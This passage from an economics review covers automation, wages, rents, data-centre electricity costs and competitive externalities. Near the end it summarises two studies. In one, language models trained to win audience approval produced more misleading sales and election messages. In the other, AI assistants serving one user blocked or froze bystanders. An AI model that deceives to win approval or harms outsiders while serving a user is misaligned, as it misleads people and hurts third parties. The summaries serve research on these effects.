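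Automation raises wages at first, because machines do more of the work and firms need people for the rest. Later, wages fall as too many workers crowd into too few tasks. By the time machines can do 90% of the tasks, output is ten times its starting level, but the wage has fallen back to 1, even though the other 10% of tasks still require people. Workers are no longer scarce at that point, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, and further automation does not change the wage.

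The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, high returns encourage people to build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages then depend on a race between automation and investment. Suppose there are always some tasks that machines can't do yet. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative parameters, the long-run results are as follows:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year forever.
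- Faster automation is better for wages up to a rate of 9% a year, at which wages grow by 18% a year.
- At 12%, wages still grow by 12% a year, but output grows by 18%, so labour's share shrinks towards zero. (The paper's proposition gives a share of one in this case, but its own growth rates imply zero.)
- Above 18%, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there.

If there is a limit to the complexity of human work and machines reach it, wages collapse however much people invest. When Korinek and Suh simulate machines that can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If machines take only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on the hardest tasks. Wages collapse here too, but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

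Two additions to the model push wages in opposite directions. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as land, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow. If AI also automates research, technological progress can make wages rise again after a collapse.

Smith cites the model to support his view that people would never become obsolete. The model partly supports this, because the wage has a floor. But in the table the floor is less than a quarter of the peak wage, and nothing in the model ensures that a person could live on it. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, wages may keep rising for a shrinking group who do work that machines still can't, while everyone else's wages fall to the floor.

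A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, though Korinek and Suh calculate that the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have produced. One employer that slowed automation alone would lose money and leave the market wage unchanged. In their model, the firms' separate decisions maximise total output, so there is no market failure. The typical household in the model gets richer even as wages collapse because it owns the machines as well as its labour, but people who own no machines would not get richer.

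### Wages that follow the cost of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a general version of the bookkeeper's ceiling. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

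He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of this work for people, because the number of people is roughly fixed. If AI made ever more machinery while only people grew food, food would become so scarce and expensive that the owners of compute would gain by moving some compute into farming. People could still work on farms, but their wages would converge to the value of the compute needed to replace them.

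Employers may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. But those jobs pay less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, because otherwise someone would automate them. So a job that only humans do doesn't necessarily pay well.

In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level above zero, rather than rising without limit as Smith expects. Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps rising with the supply of compute, so labour's share of income falls to zero. If AI also speeds up science, the model implies that wages keep growing, but more slowly than output, so labour's share still falls to zero.

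That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Even at the low end, eight billion brains have thousands of times the capacity of all today's computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

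Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI firms also want.

Restrepo's guarantee is also limited because it compares the future with an economy that has no compute at all, where people do everything. The wage in the table above meets a similar guarantee, since it never falls below 1, but it still drops by more than three quarters from its peak. Workers today already benefit from computers and other machines, so their wages could fall a long way without contradicting his result.

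In his model, individual workers can also lose while workers as a group gain. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate gradually and people have time to change jobs. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly cut wages across a whole occupation.

### Employment of young workers since 2022

Current data can't directly test these long-run predictions, because today's AI can't do all human work. A strong job market wouldn't refute them either, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise for years before they collapse. But the data can help show whether employers already hire fewer people where AI can do the work.

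*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines records from ADP, a US payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI.

They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

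The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave or be laid off. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. This pattern fits the idea that firms making separate hiring decisions can shrink a whole group's job prospects. But base pay hasn't adjusted, so these findings provide no evidence yet that wages are falling towards the cost of compute.

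Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's causal effect. Employment trends already differed somewhat between exposed and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the study, they add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms.

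### Is remote work the real cause?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is too early to blame AI for the decline in early-career hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI are often also the ones in which people can work from home. It examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The University of Warwick reported the conclusion under the title *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

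Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* reports that entry-level hiring was 29% lower in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019, while senior hiring rose by more than 5%. The decline in entry-level hiring began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which supports the article's suggestion that AI may not be the main cause.

A Federal Reserve study estimates that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). The unemployment gap between younger and older workers widened in 2020, and it soon returned to normal in jobs that require people to be physically present but not in jobs they can do remotely. Recent graduates aged 22 to 27 had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers. The economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work,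 but he finds no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Without adjusting for remote work, young workers' employment in the most exposed group of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Adjusting for it reduces the relative decline only to 15.2 points.

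Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes more difference, cutting the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together cuts it to 8.0, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs. Alternatively, AI may be especially good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

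Remote work and AI may also have acted together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. If so, remote work could explain why junior hiring began to fall in 2022, and AI could explain part of why the gap later widened.

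## Rising prices for land, energy and other scarce inputs

Workers can lose ground even if their wages never fall, because AI firms may bid up the price of things that workers need. The effect is largest for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. Economists call the income from owning such a thing rent. (What a tenant pays each month also covers the building and its repairs, so it is only partly rent in this sense.)

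### Why more bidders raise the rent

The English economist David Ricardo explained rent in 1817 by comparing fields of different quality. Suppose that with the same work, the best field yields 10 tonnes of grain, a second-grade field 7 and a third-grade field 5. While farmers can still find second-grade land for nothing, they will pay at most 3 tonnes to use the best field. If demand for grain grows until they have to farm third-grade land, rent rises from 3 tonnes to 5 on the best field and from nothing to 2 on the second-grade field, even though the owners have not improved either one.

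Rent also arises when all the land is equally good. Suppose four families want three identical plots and would pay up to 10, 9, 8 and 5 a month. The rent settles somewhere between 5 and 8, because below 5 the fourth family would outbid one of the others. Now two AI-run firms arrive, each willing to pay 20 for a plot. They take two, the first family keeps the third, and the rent rises to between 9 and 10.

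This can happen even if the firms don't know about each other. An agreement between them could help the families, because if the firms shared one plot, two families would keep their plots and the rent would be between 8 and 9. Rivalry between AI agents therefore doesn't protect tenants, and it can be worse for them than a coalition that tries to keep the rent down.

### An economy in which income quadruples

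Suppose there are 100 units of land, total income is 100 and everyone spends 30% of their income on renting land. Total rent is 30, or 0.30 a unit. Then AI agents enter the economy and total income rises to 400. The agents also spend 30% of their income on land, so total rent rises to 120, or 1.20 a unit. A tenant who earns 1 could rent one unit before the agents arrived, but the same wage now rents her only a quarter of a unit. Someone who owns 10 units and rents them out earns 12 in rent instead of 3.

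The tenant could still be better off if AI made other things cheaper. If she spends 30% of her income on land whatever the prices (a standard assumption in economics), the price of everything else would have to fall by about 45% to make up for the land she has lost. A fall that large is easy to imagine for software but harder for food, which also needs land.

How people fare as a group depends on who owns the land. In the table, human wages total 70 throughout, and the remaining 30 of the original income is rent.

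| Who owns the land | Human income | Land that humans use | Human spending on other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, before AI agents | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Humans own all of it | 190 | 47.5 | 133 |
| Humans and agents own half each | 130 | 32.5 | 91 |
| Agents own all of it | 70 | 17.5 | 49 |

Total income is 400 and the rent is the same in each of the last three rows. If humans own all the land, they choose to rent more than half of it to AI agents, and they can spend almost twice as much on other things. If agents own the land, humans have less of everything.

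These totals don't show differences between people. A tenant who owns nothing can rent only a quarter of a unit, even if all the landlords are human, while someone who owns the land she lives on can ignore the rise in rent.

### Machine labour and the return of scarcity

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe two ways in which scarce land can make workers poorer. They start with an economy in which machines can do any human job. Output is

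*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*),

where *K* is capital, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, and each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output.

If a firm adds one machine, output rises by exactly what that machine earns, so nobody else gains on balance. But labour is now more plentiful, so wages fall, and capital is scarcer relative to labour, so its return rises. Korinek and Stiglitz show that these two effects cancel out:

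(*H* + *M*)*F*ₗₗ + *KF*ₖₗ = 0.

The first term is the fall in what existing labour earns, and the second is the rise in what capital earns. For example, suppose output is the square root of *K* × (*H* + *M*), with 100 units of capital (*K*), 100 workers (*H*) and no machines (*M*). The first machine adds about 0.50 to output and earns all of it. The workers together lose about 0.25, which goes to the owners of capital.

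In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can recover in the long run if investment in capital keeps up with automation. But if production also needs something that nobody can reproduce, such as land, its limited supply eventually limits growth. Real wages then fall, and landowners collect all the rents.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models output as *T*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *T* is land and *L* is human and machine labour combined. If α is 0.3, ten times as much labour on the same land raises output and total rent about fivefold but halves the wage.

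The second way is through the prices of what people buy. Even if wages keep pace with the price of manufactured goods, they may not keep pace with rents. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine wealthy landlords occupying the centre of a city while workers move to cheaper housing on the edge and spend longer commuting. The tenant in the example above loses out in this way.

Ricardo's contemporaries had similar worries about land, but in rich countries those worries have mostly not come true in the two centuries since. Korinek and Stiglitz attribute this to investment, better technology and smaller families. Technology could help again if land becomes the main limit on growth, because inventors can earn more by getting more out of each acre, for example with taller buildings or better crops. In their model, the long-run growth rate then depends on how fast such inventions arrive. They add that governments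 can tax rent without reducing the amount of land, which could let everyone gain.

### Humans and machines as users of the same resources

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume things and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or copy themselves, and supply labour in return. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, quotes his summary: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". A machine can absorb resources in this sense without being conscious or wanting anything.

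In this framework, total output is the sum of what humans and machines absorb, and machines also contribute to that output. Korinek asks how many humans and machines an economy could sustain with a fixed amount of land or energy. Unproductive machines use resources that could have supported people, but if machines are productive enough, an economy with some of them can support more people than one with none.

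In the version with the formula above, people benefit from having machines only if

(1 − α)*A*ₘ/*s*ₘ > *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ,

where *A* is the productivity of a machine or human and *s* is the cost of its upkeep. If α is 0.3, a machine has to produce about 43% more than a human for each unit of upkeep. Machines need this advantage because they have to pay for their upkeep out of what they produce, whereas people can also live on rent from the land.

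In the outcome that supports the most people, machines receive just enough for their upkeep and humans receive all the rent. Korinek suggests this could mean either that humans own the machines or that the machines are free but have no wealth. As machines acquire more of the land, the economy supports more machines and fewer people.

He then supposes that machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

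1. Humans keep all the rents, so AI agents own none of the scarce resources.
2. AI agents have no use for any of the scarce resources needed to make what humans consume.
3. AI agents need something that only human labour can help produce.

The second condition looks unlikely to hold, since both people and data centres need land and energy. The prediction about population is less certain, because people in rich countries tend to have fewer children than people in poor ones. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that the population can fall without starvation if many people decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children.

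Even if people start out owning the land, AI agents could acquire it through voluntary sales. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to put little pressure on human budgets at first, because it mostly needs things like silicon that people don't consume. Later, it may compete with humans for land and energy. Agents that are more patient than humans, or can earn more from land, would offer prices that many owners would accept. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that humans may need a "reservation", a stock of resources they aren't allowed to sell to AI.

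Korinek thinks the process may already have begun and points to signs such as rising prices for land in Silicon Valley and for programmers' labour. But an ordinary software boom would have the same effects, so these signs are weak evidence for his framework.

### Electricity prices and data centres

Electricity provides better evidence, although data centres are imperfect stand-ins for AI agents because people own them and also use them to run ordinary software. But the companies that build data centres compete with each other, and each company's demand can raise prices for everyone on the same grid.

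PJM operates the grid for 13 US states and Washington, DC, including Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. It pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, at a price set by auction. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to Sherman (2026) in *Data centers and your electric bills*, a post for an Illinois consumer group.

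Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much the auctions would have cost without data centres. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion to data centres, or 46% of all charges over four auctions. The charges are real, but some of the demand behind them is forecast, because PJM buys capacity before many of the data centres open. Customers also haven't paid the full amount yet. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) describes it as a cost over roughly the past two years, but about $12.8 billion of it is for 2027–28 onwards, according to Hammer's breakdown in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*.

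In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, 50% more than a year earlier. PJM's market monitor attributes $11.11 of this to the effect of data centres on the capacity auctions. Its estimates leave out any effect on the price of electricity itself or on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). But other causes probably mattered too, since the average cost was $191 in January and between $85 and $120 in each of the next five months, which suggests a temporary shock.

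Data centres' effect on household bills is harder to estimate. Sherman reports that customers of Illinois's two main utilities pay 29% to 50% more for their electricity supply than two years ago, and attributes this largely to capacity auctions. But capacity makes up only about 20% of the supply charge. Even if capacity had cost nothing two years ago, it would explain only about 60% of a 50% increase.

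Hammer reports that a typical bill from one New Jersey utility rose by $26.87 a month in June 2025. The state regulator called PJM's auction the main cause, but didn't say how much of the increase was due to data centres. NPR cites an estimate that Maryland customers pay $168 to $216 more a year, mainly because of data centres.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) uses a model of US power plants to estimate that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15% in northern Virginia. Wholesale power typically makes up about half of the retail price, so the national effect on bills would be roughly half as large.

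The mechanism is close to Ricardo's. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that every plant receives. Suppose a plant that costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run sells power at $40. If extra demand brings a $60 plant into use, the first plant earns $20 more per megawatt-hour. Kay and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the increase in payments to generators goes to plants that were already cheap enough to run. Prices can also jump when grids run short. In 2025, the average running cost per megawatt-hour was $47 for gas units but $356 for oil units, according to the March version of their paper.

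Forecasts are much less certain than estimates of what has already happened. The March version predicted that data centres could raise wholesale prices by 20% to 50% by 2028. The October revision, which adds trade between regions, puts the rise at 12.3% in its preferred scenario. Virginia's legislative auditor projected in 2024 that unconstrained data centre growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) forecasts that data centres will add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to US consumer price inflation in 2030.

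### When new demand lowers prices

A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else by sharing the cost of the grid. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $900 million a year and its customers use 9 million megawatt-hours, so they pay $100 per megawatt-hour towards those costs. Data centres then add 3 million megawatt-hours. If they need new lines that cost $150 million a year, the charge falls to $87.50. If the lines cost $450 million a year, the charge rises to $112.50.

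Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* describes a study that tries to isolate the causal effect of data centres and finds that, on average, they pushed household electricity rates down. It also cites earlier research showing that prices tended to grow more slowly in states where demand grew faster. That correlation may be partly because companies look to build where they can connect to the grid quickly, which may be places with spare capacity.

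Other studies find small increases. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in retail rates after the first data centre arrived in a county. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* reports research by Ryu and Hiatt on the congestion component of local wholesale prices, which reflects crowded power lines. This component rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after a location's first data centre opened, an increase equal to about 2% of PJM's recent wholesale cost.

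These findings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence from PJM, which has little capacity to spare. Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US* reports that PJM's latest auction reached its price cap and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the grid needs to be reliable. In the neighbouring Midwestern market, capacity prices fell from over $210 per megawatt-day to between $116 and $126 after suppliers offered 3.4% more capacity, led by new solar farms.

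The evidence from electricity supports the claim that separate bidders can raise prices for everyone else while supply is tight. It gives much less support to Korinek and Stiglitz's long-run prediction, which requires a resource whose supply cannot grow. Companies can build more power plants, although these need land and fuel, and permits and new power lines can take years.

### Memory chips, land and water

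Shortages of memory chips are also temporary. The same manufacturers supply AI servers, phones and laptops, so when they shift production towards servers, other buyers pay more. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI companies placed large orders. But new factories can eventually increase supply, and past shortages have often ended in a glut.

Land, especially near cities, is closer to what Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Kay and colleagues note that data centres often locate near major urban areas and along fibre-optic cables, where they can compete with housing for land. But interest rates and planning rules also affect land prices, so a rise near a new data centre doesn't show that the data centre caused it. Many data centres also use farmland or old industrial sites where few people want to live.

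Water is scarce only in some places. Sherman reports that residents across Illinois have raised concerns about data centres depleting it. Water utilities usually base their charges on the cost of supply rather than on what the highest bidder would pay. Heavy demand from data centres may therefore lead to restrictions on use, or to higher bills for new pipes and treatment plants, even if no one bids up the price of the water itself.

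## Costs that competing firms impose on outsiders

AI-run firms can also harm people without outbidding them for anything. A data centre's backup generators may pollute the air nearby, and an agent that writes advertisements may mislead readers. Firms can do a lot of harm through such externalities without colluding, and in some markets collusion would reduce the harm.

### When a cartel does less harm

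Suppose identical firms make a product that sells for 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 10 worth of damage to neighbours, who neither make the product nor buy it. A firm with no rivals earns 80 − *Q* on each unit, so its total profit is *Q*(80 − *Q*), which is highest at 40 units.

Each of *n* competing firms chooses its output, *q*, taking its rivals' output as given. One more unit earns the firm 80 − *Q* but lowers the price by 1 on the *q* units it already sells. The firm therefore stops expanding when *q* = 80 − *Q*. Since *Q* = *nq*, total output is 80*n*/(*n* + 1).

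| Number of firms | Output | Price | Firms' profits | Buyers' gain | Harm to neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 640 | 2,432 |
| Very many | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Social optimum | 70 | 30 | 700 | 2,450 | 700 | 2,450 |

(The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. The total is profits plus the buyers' gain, minus the harm.)

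If the four firms formed a cartel, they would cut their output from 64 units to 40 to raise their joint profit, and the harm to the neighbours would fall from 640 to 400 as a side effect. Competing firms produce more because each considers how its extra output lowers the price on its own sales, but not on the other firms' sales.

The neighbours always do best when the firms collude, but the total is lowest with a single firm, because buyers lose more than the neighbours gain. So this example isn't a general argument for cartels. A single firm would produce a better total than unlimited competition only if the harm were more than 20 a unit.

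If AI agents owned the firms and other AI-run firms bought the product, people would bear the harm and receive none of the gains.

In a 1969 article on market structure and external harm, the economist James Buchanan used this kind of case to warn about taxes. The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, here 10 a unit. With very many firms, the tax cuts output from 80 to 70, the ideal level. But a single firm would cut its output from 40 to 35, and the total would fall from 2,000 to 1,838. Even with four firms, the tax would lower the total from 2,432 to 2,352.

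*Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) explains that when polluting firms have market power, the ideal remedy combines a tax on the harm with a subsidy for output, though an environmental regulator may only have authority over the harm. It also cites evidence that US electricity companies with market power held back output to raise prices, and that emissions happened to fall too.

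### Overuse of a common resource

Competing firms can also harm each other by drawing on a resource that none of them controls, such as a fishery or an aquifer (an underground store of water). Suppose firms cool their computers with water from one aquifer. Each pump lowers the water level for the others, so when *X* pumps are running, each yields 100 − *X* units of water. Running a pump costs the value of 20 units of water.

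By the same arithmetic as before, a single firm would run 40 pumps, four firms 64 and very many firms 80. Together, the 80 pumps raise a third less water than the 40 would, and the firms' combined profit falls from 1,600 to zero. Nobody gains from the lower water level, whereas in the previous example much of what firms lost through competition went to buyers as lower prices. A village with one small well in the same aquifer gets 60 units of water if a single firm runs the pumps, 36 if four firms do and 20 if very many do.

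Every extra pump does some damage here, unlike in Manheim's threshold model. Manheim also suggests that uncoordinated agents may find it easier and more rewarding to influence things that other agents don't already influence. If so, AI agents might move on to resources with few users and few rules, and regulators who watched only crowded resources would notice late.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fishing and farming communities that preserved shared resources by agreeing on limits and punishing members who broke them. AI agents might be good at this, since they could monitor every pump continuously. Such an agreement would be a coalition. It could help the village by leaving more water in the ground, but the members could also agree to shut the village out.

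### Layoffs that cost rivals their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms may automate more than is good even for the firms themselves. Workers are also customers, so replacing them reduces sales. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, but its rivals bear most of the fall in sales.

Their illustrative figures, scaled to a wage of $100, show how this works in an industry of seven firms. AI can do a worker's task for $30, which saves the employer $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $70. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share sales equally, so her former employer loses $5 and its six rivals lose $30 in total.

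The cost of fitting AI to a task rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm that saves $70 and loses $5 in sales on each task it automates keeps going until this cost reaches $65, at 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales per task and stop at 35%.

With *N* firms, each firm automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales and *k* measures how fast the fitting cost rises. If the firms acted together, they would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap grows with the number of firms.

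Compared with no automation, the firms gain $6.13 per job if they stop at 35% automation, but only $1.63 if they compete. If very many firms compete, they gain nothing. Workers' income per original job is $75.50 at 35% automation and $54.50 at the higher rate that competition produces.

If four of the seven firms agreed to limit automation, they would automate 50% of their tasks, while the other three would still automate 65%. Only an agreement among all seven would close the gap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such an agreement would last, because every member would gain by breaking it and firms can't see how much their rivals have automated. AI might make rivals' automation easier to see if firms let each other's agents inspect their systems.

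They also find that more productive AI makes the problem worse. Each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating further, but these gains cancel out when every firm does it. Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate, but they don't remove the gap unless wages fall so far that automation is no longer profitable.

### How much does the layoff model prove?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas overstate the result when they call it a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody's gain, because customers who still have their incomes benefit. In their basic model, firms produce the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so the lost spending only lowers the price, which makes it a pecuniary externality. The model's measure of welfare leaves out the customers' benefit because it adds up profits and wages in money. (They acknowledge a similar limitation when they consider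 AI that raises output.) The workers still lose, because the industry has other customers too, so the price falls by less than the workers' income.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, the seven firms would automate 61% of their tasks instead of 65%. Owners might spend or invest the rest in other industries, whose sales would then rise. Korinek and Suh found no market failure in their model of automation, in which people spend or invest everything they earn. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that studying a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers buy less from every industry. Which side is right depends on what owners do with their profits, and on whether governments and central banks make up for lost spending.

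The effect can also reverse if laid-off workers eventually find better-paid jobs. Automation then creates customers for other firms, and competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, because displaced workers have typically suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

Their model predicts that profits would fall during mass layoffs, whereas standard models predict that cheaper production raises profits. They accept that AI hasn't yet displaced enough workers to test this, and they present their result as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way. US payroll data show no widespread job losses, which is consistent with that caution.

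### Language models tuned to win customers and votes

Competition can also reward firms for misleading people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer. Each message was based on a real product description, candidate's biography or news article, with 1,024 of each used for training and another 1,024 of each for testing.

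For each item, the model wrote two messages. Another language model played twenty people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI system compared the test messages with the source material and flagged misleading ones.

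The table shows the results for the second version. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
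| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, a model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

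The effect was similar on human and simulated customers. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version, and people preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

Some of the increases are too small to mean much. When El and Zou checked the untrained Llama's sales pitches three times, the checker flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them, so a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% could be noise. The rise in false social media posts by Qwen is much clearer. The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages still became more common on average, but false election claims didn't.

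The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of competition. The messages that competed during training came from the same model, and El and Zou didn't vary the number of sellers. A monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could train its model in the same way. The experiment does show that training for approval can increase deception without anyone asking for it. Competition matters because it gives every seller a stronger reason to train this way, and an honest seller may lose customers to one that does so.

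The simulated customers had to choose between pitches without seeing the original product description. El and Zou suggest that real customers who know more about a product could punish false claims. They also point out that customers may come to rely on AI agents to shop for them, and sellers would then train their models to persuade those agents. Such agents might check every claim against a database, or have weaknesses that sellers could learn to exploit.

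### Assistants that help one person at another's expense

An assistant can harm outsiders without misleading anyone. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that served one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. In a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, the user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square, and a new target appeared whenever they succeeded.

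The bystander's empowerment was measured by how much their own actions affected where they ended up three steps later. It was high if they could reach many squares by choosing different moves, and low if they were stuck in a corner. An assistant disempowered the bystander if it left them with less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, out of 100 for each set of abilities.

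| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's target or blocked their path. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-helping assistants froze the bystander so often because they treated the bystander's movements as interference.

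The rates close to 50% are hard to interpret. The definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect would also disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts. The difference between 27% and 96% is more informative because it shows that an assistant with the same abilities can be fairly harmless or very harmful to outsiders, depending on its objective.

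Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant told to increase the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally. In the 106 layouts where a user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their targets less often. A company that sold this assistant would therefore be asking customers to pay for a benefit to strangers, and a rival could offer them the user-only version.

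Each grid had only one assistant, so the experiment didn't test competition either. The bystander also never learned to avoid the assistant. If most people had assistants, each person would be a bystander to every assistant except their own, and people without one would be bystanders to all of them. Whether the effects of rival assistants on bystanders would cancel out or add up is still unknown.

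### Making competition work against the harm

Competition lowers prices, and it can also spread cleaner methods if firms have to pay for the harm they do. Suppose that, in the first example, a new process raises the cost of a unit from 20 to 24 but cuts the harm from 10 to 2. Without a tax, a firm that adopts it loses its customers to cheaper rivals. If a tax makes firms pay for the harm, the clean process costs 26 a unit and the old one costs 30. With many competing firms, each then has to switch or leave the market. Output is 74 units and total harm is 148, compared with 800 without a tax.

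*A Mean Field Game approach for pollution regulation of competitive firms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about pollution limits that use tradable permits. A firm with market power can meet such a limit partly by producing less, which also raises its price. A firm with many rivals has less control over its price, so it has more reason to cut the pollution from each unit instead. In the paper's model, more competition leads to more output, lower prices and a better response to regulation.

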